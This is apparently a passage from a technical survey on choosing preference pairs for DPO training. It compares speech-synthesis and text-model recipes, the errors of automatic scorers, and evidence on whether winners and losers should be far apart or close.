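|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 5.4 |
| B | 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 5.6 |
| C | 1 | 7% | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| D | 1 | 7% | 0.66 | 5.2 |
| E | 2 | 13% | 0.58 | 5.8 |
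| F | 3 | 20% | 0.68 | 5.5 |
| G | 4 | 27% | 0.55 | 6.0 |
| H | 10 | 67% | 0.49 | 9.8 |

A and B tie for first place on word error rate alone, and choosing between them at random could make A the winner even though it ranks only fifth for voice similarity. C wins on voice similarity alone, despite a wrong word. If the developer ranks the samples on each metric and adds the ranks, B comes first. H comes last by every method.

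A stricter rule uses the limits from Feng and colleagues' first round of training, without their third metric. The winner's error rate must be more than 5 percentage points lower than the loser's, and its voice similarity more than 0.01 higher. The winner's error rate can be at most 30% and the loser's at most 60%. The rule also includes Liu and colleagues' length limit of 1.5.

Eight samples make 28 possible pairs. The seven pairs with H drop out because H has too many errors even for a loser and is more than 1.5 times as long as any other sample. Two of the remaining 21 pairs, A with B and C with D, have equal error rates, and the metrics disagree on six others. For example, A has fewer errors than C but sounds less like the target voice. Removing these eight pairs leaves 13.

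These 13 pairs overlap heavily. G loses in six of them, while E loses in four and wins in one. Keeping a single pair per prompt avoids this overlap, and B against G would be the natural choice. But excluding H means the model gets no direct training against its worst failure.

*AlignDPO* would treat the same samples differently, because its rule requires a winner to match every word of a text this long. Only A and B could win, and C would count as a hallucination for its one wrong word.

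### Current recipes

| Recipe | Samples per prompt | Scorer | Conditions on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, text | 4, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Judge model | Best score above 6 out of 10, gap of at least 2, length ratio at most 1.5 |
| *AlignDPO*, speech | 20–30 | Word errors, voice similarity, timing of words | Clean winner, hallucinated loser, winner closer in voice, two recognisers agree |
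| Feng and colleagues, speech | 8, temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9 | Word errors and two similarity measures | Winner ahead on all three, limits on both sides' errors |
| Li and colleagues, speech with laughs and coughs | 8, top-p 0.9, top-k 30 | Errors in words and non-verbal sounds | Best against worst |
| Li, Hou and colleagues, noisy speech | 32, top-k 50 | Predicted listener rating | Four best against four worst |

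Liu and colleagues ended up with 154,561 pairs for their eight-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for a larger one, each set drawn from that model's own answers. They trained for two passes with a $\beta$ of 0.5, while *AlignDPO* uses 0.05. Their main evaluation covers only the finished models, so it doesn't measure how much the preference training or its filters contributed. *AlignDPO* does compare results before and after preference training. Plain DPO on its 156,000 pairs cut the word error rate from 14.2% to 7.0%, and adding a loss term that trains the model to keep its speech in step with the text cut it to 5.2%.

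### What scorers get wrong

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score outputs. In speech, the closest equivalent is a predictor of listener ratings, such as UTMOS, which Li, Hou and colleagues used to rank their 32 candidates. On recordings without echo, the predicted rating rose from 3.91 to 4.21 out of five after DPO, but similarity to the original speaker's voice fell from 0.691 to 0.651. UTMOS doesn't measure speaker similarity, so the ranking didn't favour candidates that preserved the voice.

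They also ran a listening test on a version trained with an added SFT loss, and this version had kept more of the speaker's voice. Twenty people compared it with the starting model on 30 recordings, and it received 63% of the votes. The listeners judged naturalness and comfort, so the test didn't measure whether the recordings still sounded like the same speaker.

A judge model is a general language model that scores outputs according to written instructions. It can assess qualities that no formula captures, such as whether an answer is useful, but it may disagree with people. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate speech from their SFT baseline and from a model trained on ranked pairs. For naturalness, it gave the baseline an average of 2.37 out of five and the preference-trained model 2.97. Human listeners had no clear preference, choosing the baseline in 34.9% of comparisons and the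 preference-trained model in 34.5%. Gemini evaluated only the finished models. If it had ranked the training samples, the model might have learned differences that people don't hear or don't care about.

Automatic metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, but each measures something narrow. In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) show that a poorly chosen metric can be badly misleading. Their model continues a speech prompt of about three seconds. They transcribed the continuations and first ranked them by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Low perplexity usually indicates fluent text, but meaningless repetition also scores very well, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has occurred several times. They therefore barred continuations with too many repeated word pairs from being winners.

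Even with this filter, the model improved its score without making more sense. Perplexity fell from 114.9 to 52.1, while accuracy at telling a story's real ending from an unrelated one fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. When a small judge model ranked the continuations instead, perplexity fell only to 100.5, but accuracy rose to 74.2%. GPT-4o, which was not used for the ranking, also scored these continuations higher.

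Error rates from speech recognisers can also miss errors, because an ordinary recogniser transcribes words and ignores non-verbal sounds such as laughs. Li and colleagues compared ranking samples with an ordinary recogniser and with one that also transcribes non-verbal sounds. Training lowered the error rate on those sounds from 32.8% to 25.8% with the ordinary recogniser and to 21.3% with the specialised one. Counting each non-verbal error ten times lowered it further, to 18.1%, but raised the error rate on words from 2.1% to 2.5%. Both error rates were still lower than before training.

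An answer checker compares the final answer with a known correct one. This works for mathematics, code with tests and other tasks with definite answers, but a response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge from screenshots whether an action on a phone was a valid step towards the user's goal. The model writes a rationale and then answers yes or no. A response with the correct verdict becomes a winner, whatever the rationale, and one with the wrong verdict becomes a loser. Checkers are more informative when a correct guess is unlikely, and here always answering yes would be correct for 58% of the training data.

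### One metric or several

Tian and colleagues compared four ways to rank the same speech model's samples: by speaker similarity, by predicted listener rating, by word error rate, and by a combination of all three. For the combination, they ranked the ten samples from 0 to 9 on each metric, added the ranks, and chose the samples with the lowest totals as winners.

Each metric improved most when it was used to rank the samples. But ranking by any single metric also improved the other two, which suggests that the metrics are correlated, perhaps because a bad sample is often bad in several ways. The combined ranking gave large and balanced gains on all three, and Tian and colleagues adopted it. In *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that pairs targeting intelligibility also improved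 naturalness, voice similarity and audio quality.

In speech restoration, Junan Zhang and colleagues found less spillover. They ranked samples by one metric at a time and compared the results with those from pairs whose winner was better on all four metrics. The table shows scores for a model that generates speech token by token.

| Ranked by | Listening quality | Signal quality | Content preservation | Voice preservation |
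|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.556 | 3.294 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| Listening quality | 4.810 | 3.300 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| Signal quality | 4.600 | 3.317 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| Content preservation | 4.612 | 3.291 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Voice preservation | 4.577 | 3.285 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| All four | 4.850 | 3.331 | 0.803 | 0.904 |

Ranking by any one metric raised the score on that metric. Ranking by listening quality lowered content preservation, and ranking by content or voice lowered signal quality, but these losses are tiny and come from one test set, so they are weak evidence of harm. Requiring all four metrics to agree had a more noticeable benefit. Those pairs gave the best score on three metrics and came within 0.001 of the best on the fourth, and they beat the listening-quality pairs on listening quality. One possible reason is that any metric is sometimes wrong, and a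 pair is less likely to be mislabelled when all four agree.

Requiring all the metrics to agree uses up more samples. If four metrics were independent and each equally likely to favour either sample, all four would agree on only one pair in eight. Eight samples form 28 pairs, so 3.5 would be usable on average. Real metrics are usually correlated, so more pairs survive. Adding ranks wastes less because it always produces an order, but a winner can then have a worse voice than the loser if it does better on other metrics. If this happens often, the model may learn to accept a worse voice in exchange for gains on those metrics.

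### Ground truth as the yardstick

A metric can use ground truth to help choose the winner from several samples. In Zhang and colleagues' restoration experiments, the content metric compares each sample with the clean original recording. The model that had collapsed when trained with the originals as winners improved when they were used only for this comparison.

Ranking samples by their similarity to the ground truth avoids much of the source problem, because a feature that appears only in the ground truth cannot separate two samples. For example, a faint hiss on every human recording can't affect which sample wins unless some samples hiss more than others and the metric rewards the resemblance. Li, Hou and colleagues partly compared using the ground truth as the winner with using it as a reference. Using the clean original as the winner left the predicted rating almost unchanged, at 3.92,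 while using the best-rated sample raised it to 4.17. The comparison is only partial because their rating metric needs no reference, although the originals still guided the sampling.

For tasks with one correct answer, an answer checker uses the ground truth in the same way. Guo and colleagues checked the model's verdicts against human-reviewed labels. They accepted any wording as long as the verdict was right.

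Comparing samples with a reference is less reliable when many different outputs would be good. Suppose a reference translation is "The meeting was postponed until Friday." One sample reads "They put the meeting off till Friday" and another "The meeting was postponed until Monday." The second shares five of the reference's six words and the first only three, so a simple word-overlap score would rank the translation with the wrong day higher. Metrics that compare meanings reduce this problem but don't remove it.

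Ranking several outputs with a metric is older than DPO. In the early 2000s, translation systems produced long lists of candidate translations, and researchers trained a second model to rerank them, using reference translations to measure each candidate's quality. This left the translation model unchanged. Later methods trained the generator itself to rank candidates. BRIO, a summarisation method from 2022, scores candidate summaries by their overlap with a reference and trains the model to give better candidates higher probability.

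Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google developed sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) in the same year. It samples outputs from a fine-tuned model and measures how close each is to the reference in the model's internal representations. One version of its loss for a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the sample closer to the reference and $\delta$ is a chosen gap. Once the winner's log-probability leads by $\delta$, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. DPO's loss fades gradually instead, and it measures changes from a reference model. A 2023 version of SLiC replaced similarity to a reference with human preferences, which brought it close to the way people now use DPO.

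### What ranking cannot supply

The winner can be no better than the best sample. If the model has a probability $p$ of producing a good output, the chance of getting at least one in $N$ samples is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 2%, four samples contain a good one 8% of the time, eight samples 15% and 32 samples 48%. If the model never produces a correct answer, ranking cannot select one, whereas ground truth could provide one.

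This limits the training data, but the trained model can still score higher than the winners it learned from. Before preference training, the best of Tian and colleagues' ten samples had an average predicted rating of 4.14. Afterwards, the average over all samples was 4.23. DPO had pushed the model past the winners, in the direction that leads from losers to winners. However, the same predictor helped to rank the pairs, so part of the gain may be specific to it. On the other two metrics, the average improved but didn't reach the best-of-ten results from before training, with a word error rate of 3.0% against 1.4% and a voice similarity of 0.667 against 0.722.

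A pair also needs a worse output. With an answer checker, a prompt gives a pair only if some samples are right and some are wrong. If each of $N$ samples is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. For four samples, this is 88% if the model is right half the time, but only 19% if it is right 95% or 5% of the time. Ranking therefore concentrates training on prompts of moderate difficulty. Liu and colleagues' data may show this effect. For one mathematics source, their smaller model produced 5,000 pairs each at low and medium reasoning effort, but only 874 at high effort. Longer reasoning may have made all four answers correct more often, although some answers may also have exceeded the 64,000-token limit.

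If the samples are identical, they cannot form a preference pair. Raising the temperature makes them more varied, but a very high temperature mainly adds random mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use.

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring samples also selects for the scorer's errors. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of the top sample's lead reflects true quality. Random errors tend to cancel over many pairs and only weaken the signal, but a bias favours the same feature in pair after pair, and the model can learn that feature as easily as it learns the source of a ground-truth winner.

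Testing the trained model with the scorer that ranked its samples can hide such a bias. Li and colleagues used the same specialised recogniser for ranking and testing, although they also ran a listening test. *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment* (2026) warns that speech preference training often relies on a single judge in this way, and compares the risk to language models favouring their own answers. *AlignDPO* uses one tool to rank samples for alignment and another to detect hallucinations in the final test. About half of the utterances the second tool flagged were fine, but human reviewers confirmed the improvement, finding hallucinations in 24 of 53 clips from the starting model, 10 from plain DPO and 5 from the full method.

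Finally, DPO uses the order of two samples but ignores the size of the gap between them, and the samples usually come from the starting checkpoint, so they become outdated as the model trains. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates new samples throughout training and weights each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. *Align2Speak* (2025) compares the two methods on a model from *Koel-TTS* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025), which had ranked the model's outputs with speech-recognition and speaker-verification metrics. DPO reduced the character error rate from 2.68% to 0.89%, and GRPO reduced it to 0.56%, although the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. GRPO had a clearer advantage in voice similarity, which it raised from 0.637 to 0.759, while DPO raised it to 0.667.

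*Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026) likewise found that DPO on a fixed set of pairs did worse than the alternatives. GRPO uses fresher samples than DPO and also uses the scores differently, so the comparison in *Align2Speak* can't separate the two effects. GRPO also relies on the scorer throughout training, so it can exploit a biased metric at least as easily as DPO.

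## How far apart winner and loser should be

After ranking a batch of samples, you still have to choose which two to pair. The best could go with the worst, or with something in the middle. Published results conflict. Some groups got better models by keeping only pairs with a wide gap, and others by keeping only pairs with a narrow one, partly because they measure the gap differently.

### Three measures of distance

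An external scorer measures the quality gap. The implicit margin has to come from a model that has already had some preference training, because the margin starts at zero for every pair. Textual distance measures how much the two outputs differ, regardless of quality, for example by counting the words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Papers that call a pair "hard" or "difficult" may mean that either its quality gap or its implicit margin is small.

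Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" In one pair, the winner is "It boils at about 70 °C" and the loser is "It boils at about 100 °C". In another, the winner is "Water boils at about 70 °C there because the air pressure is only a third of that at sea level" and the loser is the first pair's winner. The figures below are made up, apart from the word counts.

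| | Quality gap (out of 10) | Implicit margin | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer against wrong answer | 7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Long right answer against short right answer | 1 | 3.0 | 15 |

These margins could come from a model whose earlier preference training favoured long explanations. The first pair is easy by the scorer's measure but hard by the model's, and the second is the reverse. A rule that keeps only pairs with wide gaps would therefore select the first pair if it used the scorer's measure and the second if it used the model's.

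### Which of 200 samples to reject

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied how well the usual rule, pairing the best sample with the worst, works when there are many samples. They used four models: Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of both. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

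Increasing the number of samples per prompt did not steadily improve any of the four models, even though the best of a larger batch is usually better. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

One reason may be that the worst sample in a larger batch tends to have a lower reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest and lowest rewards are as follows.

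| Samples | Expected worst | Expected best | Gap | Share of outputs below the expected worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | μ − 1.16σ | μ + 1.16σ | 2.3σ | 12% |
| 20 | μ − 1.87σ | μ + 1.87σ | 3.7σ | 3% |
| 200 | μ − 2.75σ | μ + 2.75σ | 5.5σ | 0.3% |
| 400 | μ − 2.97σ | μ + 2.97σ | 5.9σ | 0.15% |

With five samples, the loser is a poor answer of a kind that the model gives fairly often. With 200, it is a freak that turns up a few times in a thousand, so making it rarer changes little in ordinary use. (Xiao and colleagues use the approximation σ√(2 log n) for the distance from the mean. It gives 1.79σ for 5 samples and 3.26σ for 200, which overstates both extremes but shows the same trend.)

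They then chose winners and losers by position in the distribution. From 200 samples per prompt, they took the best, the worst and the responses nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained each of four models on all 21 possible pairings of these seven positions, for a total of 84 training runs. In most cases, the best pairing was a winner at μ + 2σ with a loser at μ − 2σ. For the instruction-tuned Llama, this pairing scored 48.2%.

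They repeated 11 of the pairings on that model with 400 samples per prompt. Before training, its win rate was 23.8%.

| Loser | Winner: best of 400 | Winner: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |

The scores fall sharply when the loser is the worst response or close to the winner, but change little in between. With the best response as the winner, moving the loser from μ − 2σ to the average lowers the score by less than one point. The loser's exact position therefore seems to matter less than avoiding those two extremes.

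Xiao and colleagues suggest that a very wide reward gap saturates the loss, so that the model overfits to outliers. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO's loss doesn't use the size of the reward gap. The results don't track the width of the gap either. Pairing the best of 400 samples with one at μ − 2σ scored 49.1%, while pairing one at μ + 2σ with the worst of 400 scored 39.4%, even though the two gaps are about equal if rewards are normally distributed.

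The problem may lie in the worst responses. Real rewards are often skewed, so the worst response may be much further from the mean than in the table of extremes. It may also be obviously broken, for example by repeating itself or stopping halfway, which would give the model an easy difference to learn. Reading a few hundred of these losers would be an easy way to check.

The final recipe takes the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of five random ones as the loser. Xiao and colleagues describe this loser as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages μ − 1.16σ and falls below μ − 2σ only 11% of the time. The worst of about 27 samples would average μ − 2σ. The recipe probably works because losers near μ − σ do almost as well. All four models improved as the number of candidates for the winner rose from 5 to 200, except that the instruction-tuned Llama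 got slightly worse after 100.

The gain is modest for the computation involved. Meng and colleagues, who developed the related method SimPO, had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same Llama model with five samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues used 80 times as many samples to reach 49.1%.

### Results in favour of wide gaps

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit. They defined the gap between winner and loser as the number of constraints that one response meets and the other breaks. If the winner broke a constraint, they reversed that constraint in the instruction, so every winner met every constraint.

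One experiment used three training sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the gap between winner and loser. On SysBench, the model satisfied 83.2% of constraints after training on gaps of three or more, 82.9% after gaps of two, and 80.9% after gaps of one. On the last turn of Multi-IF, a test of multi-turn conversations, the corresponding figures were 61.3%, 59.8% and 59.4%. These differences are small, and the sets also differ in how much information they contain, since a pair with a gap of three covers three constraints.

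Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found a similar pattern in general chat data. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap below one point, so keeping only pairs with wide gaps would remove much of the dataset.

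Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also recommend selecting pairs with wide margins, arguing that noisy pairs shrink the parameters that DPO learns. They combine external and implicit margins into one estimate of how likely a pair's label is to be correct. When they repeatedly generated new pairs and trained on them, selecting a quarter of the new data improved results by roughly 3%.

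Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used the implicit margin instead. For each held-out pair, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, which covered four models and different subsets of the data. Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so they replaced this measure with validation loss, which is a pair's DPO loss under a model trained on the other half of the dataset. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.93.

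They then removed the pairs with the highest validation loss, keeping the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of Argilla's smaller, cleaner set of 7,000 pairs. All four models, which had seven to nine billion parameters, did better on both datasets than when trained on all the pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

### Results in favour of narrow gaps

Qi and colleagues used a preference-trained Llama 3 model to calculate the implicit margin of each pair, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an eight-billion-parameter model that scored 2.6% before preference training.

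| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on pairs selected by margin scored about one point higher than training on a random tenth of the data. The random tenth did nearly as well as the full dataset, or better, which suggests that much of the data is redundant.

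Length accounts for part of the advantage of small-margin pairs. Their responses were longer than average, so Qi and colleagues also tried selecting the longest tenth of the pairs. They trained reward models on each selection from Skywork and tested how often these scored the right response higher. Accuracy was 71.9% with random pairs, 73.0% with the longest and 75.9% with the smallest margins.

These results contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who discard the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep. The DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so sorting by highest validation loss is the same as sorting by smallest margin. Neither group takes the absolute value of the margin, so both count pairs with negative margins as the hardest.

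Qi and colleagues included Gao and colleagues' method as a baseline, and it scored lower than their own on all four datasets. But they restricted every method to 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues keep half or more, and the easiest tenth of a dataset may be too easy. In describing the baseline, Qi and colleagues also mention a reward model's uncertainty, which Gao and colleagues' ranking doesn't use.

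Even Qi and colleagues' results suggest that some pairs are too hard. On SHP, reward models reached 70.6% accuracy when trained on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, but only 62.8% when trained on the smallest 5%. SHP has 385,000 pairs, so 5% is still about 19,000, and a shortage of data seems unlikely to be the cause. Wrong labels may be concentrated among the pairs with the very smallest margins. Training on a random 5% would help show whether the drop comes from too little data or from wrong labels.

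### Different training for close pairs, and a different order

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, keeps the close pairs but trains only on their winners. It applies DPO to pairs in order from the widest rating gap to the narrowest, then switches to SFT on the winner when the gap falls below 0.5. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fall below that threshold.

The switch is meant to keep DPO from making the winners of close pairs less probable. On Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% with DPO and 14.4% with MixDPO. But on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, MixDPO scored lower than DPO, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

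The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval score to 6.5%, and at 1.5, where about half of the pairs went to SFT, the score was 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. Pang and colleagues also compared three treatments of the close pairs: DPO, SFT and leaving them out. SFT gave the best length-corrected score, but a final round of SFT on the winners of other pairs might have helped as much. They note that the SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers, which would raise a length-corrected score whichever pairs the winners came from.

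Training on pairs from easy to hard is a form of curriculum learning. Pang and colleagues found that it improved DPO compared with a random order. Gao and colleagues found that once they had removed the hard pairs, training on the easy ones in sorted order and in random order gave similar results.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested an existing curriculum method that sorts pairs by GPT-4's scores. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, Llama 3.1 8B beat its own SFT version in 74.2% of comparisons after training with the curriculum and 77.6% after ordinary DPO on the full dataset. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 61.0% and 61.4%. These results suggest that a curriculum does little to make up for badly chosen pairs.

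A curriculum can also change what the pairs compare. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems in two phases. The first pairs the best of eight solution strategies with each of the others, with an average gap of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second compares better and worse attempts at the same strategy and deliberately mixes gap sizes, with 45% of pairs at 0.30 or more, 30% between 0.15 and 0.30, and 25% below 0.15. The close pairs are meant to teach small improvements in execution after the model has learned to choose a strategy. Because the phases teach different things, the gains from the whole method don't show how much the order of the gaps contributed.

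### Quality gap per unit of difference

A wide quality gap is most useful if the two responses differ in little else. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned this idea into a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must change to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 prevents division by zero.

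Suppose the right and wrong Everest answers have a reward gap of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, an edit distance of 1 and a log-probability difference of 2. That pair scores 0.168/4 = 0.042. If the long and short answers have a reward gap of 0.1, an edit distance of 15 and a log-probability difference of 20, that pair scores 0.025/36 = 0.0007, about one-sixtieth as much.

Huang and Goyal trained several small models on pairs from different sources and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for log-probability difference. In these data, large differences in wording or probability predicted smaller improvements at least as strongly as a large reward gap predicted larger ones.

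They also used DCRM to choose new pairs from existing samples. For Llama 3.2 1B, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the widest reward gap raised the length-corrected win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with the model's own samples, and from 19.4% to 21.7% with samples from Mistral. For Llama 2 7B with its own samples, the rate hardly changed, at 22.4%. It fell to 14.8% when they left the reward gap out of the formula, so choosing similar responses is not enough alone.

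The formula is a rough heuristic. It adds edit distance, which is a count of tokens, to a difference in log-probability. Edit distance tends to grow with length, so the formula favours short responses. When Huang and Goyal left out edit distance, Llama 2's AlpacaEval score rose to 24.0%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 16.1% to 14.6%.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined the quality gap with the implicit margin instead. At DPO's theoretical optimum the two are equal, so subtracting one from the other estimates how much the model still has to learn from a pair:

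$$M_{AP} = |\text{quality gap}| - |\text{implicit margin}|$$

A pair scores highly if the reward model's margin is large and the language model's implicit margin is small. Taking the absolute value of each margin before subtracting protects against some of the reward model's errors. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model had an implicit margin of −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. Simple subtraction gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would make this mislabelled pair a top choice. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. However, the formula also gives a low score to a correctly labelled pair that the language model confidently ranks the wrong way round.

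For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest $M_{AP}$ gave better results than selecting by quality gap or implicit margin alone. But the implicit margin is proportional to β, so the formula ranks pairs almost entirely by quality gap when β is very small and almost entirely by implicit margin when β is very large.

### Pairs that suit one model and not another

Anyone who uses a fixed rule about gaps assumes that a good pair is good for every model. Zizhuo Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating each pair's influence, which is how much a training step on that pair would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They computed it as the dot product of the pair's gradient with the average gradient of the validation pairs.

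In one experiment, researchers divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and made the average margin negative. Training on the highest third kept increasing the average margin, but the loss eventually rose too, because the margins on some pairs became very large while those on many others shrank. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

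Computing influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a one-billion-parameter model. The practical version takes about five minutes. It replaces influence with two measures that correlate with it, the implicit margin and the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a model trained on the validation set. It keeps pairs in the middle range of both.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this selection kept 64% of the data and raised the win rate against the SFT model from 77.6% to 84.0%. Selecting the same amount by $M_{AP}$ or a similar rule can come close. $M_{AP}$ scored 80.0% on this model and 67.8% on Qwen3 8B, slightly above this selection's 67.3%. Training Llama only on the pairs this selection discarded still gave a win rate of 64.3%, so those pairs were less useful but still had some value.

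The pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, and more within a model family than between families. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that models learn pairs in a similar order, because the same pairs may be harder for different models even if the models differ in how hard a pair can be before it stops helping.

### Testing the explanations

Label noise is the most common explanation for poor results with close pairs. Suppose a scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point for each response. The scorer then ranks a pair wrongly 36% of the time if the true gap is half a point, but less than 2% of the time if it is three points. Xiang Huang and colleagues use label noise to explain the advantage of their wide-gap pairs, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

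To test whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. The result rules out the possibility that most of the hard labels were backwards, but the labels could still have been close to random, because reversing a set in which half the labels are wrong leaves half of them wrong.

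They ruled out two other causes more convincingly. Changing the learning rate didn't help, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch, which should have kept the model from forgetting the easy pairs when it reached the hard ones.

Huang and Goyal provide the best evidence on shallow cues in distant pairs. They asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between winner and loser in 200 pairs from each dataset. In pairs of Llama 2's own samples, 42% of these differences concerned something relevant, such as accuracy, and favoured the winner. When Gemma's response was always the winner and Mistral's always the loser, the figure was 36%.

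They then compared the model's answers before and after training in the same way. Of the changes, 30% were useful after training on the model's own samples and 19% after training on the Gemma–Mistral pairs. Gemma's responses also contained more emojis than Mistral's, and the trained model picked up such stylistic habits. This shows that models learn irrelevant differences along with relevant ones, though the datasets also differed in the quality of their responses. This effect can't directly explain Xiao and colleagues' results, because both responses in their pairs came from the same model.

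Some of the conflict arises because papers measure the gap differently. A pair can have a wide quality gap and a small implicit margin, so advice to prefer one doesn't contradict advice to prefer the other, and the results for $M_{AP}$ support combining them. But differences in measurement don't explain why Gao and colleagues disagree with Qi and colleagues, because both groups use the implicit margin.

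Model capacity may affect how many hard pairs are useful, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with Qi and colleagues either. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard. The best share was 64% for the model with three billion parameters and 81% for the one with 14 billion. These figures come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, on one dataset and one model family. Qi and colleagues' main model had eight billion parameters, which is within the range where Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs hurt performance.

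The models that calculated the margins may be more important. Gao and colleagues' models had trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that goes against the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues' model had learned its preferences from other data, so a small margin might only mean that the difference is subtle or unfamiliar. An experiment could test this by ranking one dataset with both kinds of model and training on the hardest and easiest pairs from each ranking.

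## Whether the winner's quality, the loser's quality or their source matters most

A better winner or a worse loser widens the gap in quality between them, and most experiments on this gap change both at once. Pan and colleagues varied the two separately and concluded that the winner's quality matters far more. Under a rival idea, the delta learning hypothesis, a model learns from the difference between the two outputs, so even a pair of poor outputs can improve a model that already writes better ones.

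### Better winners or worse losers

Pan and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2 and gathered five responses to each, some from the datasets and some from Mistral models. They used a reward model's scores to sort the five into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. In one set of runs, they kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser, and in the other they kept the worst response as the loser and varied the winner. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

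| Winner | Loser | UltraFeedback: average reward gap | UltraFeedback: win rate (%) | Open Assistant 2: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
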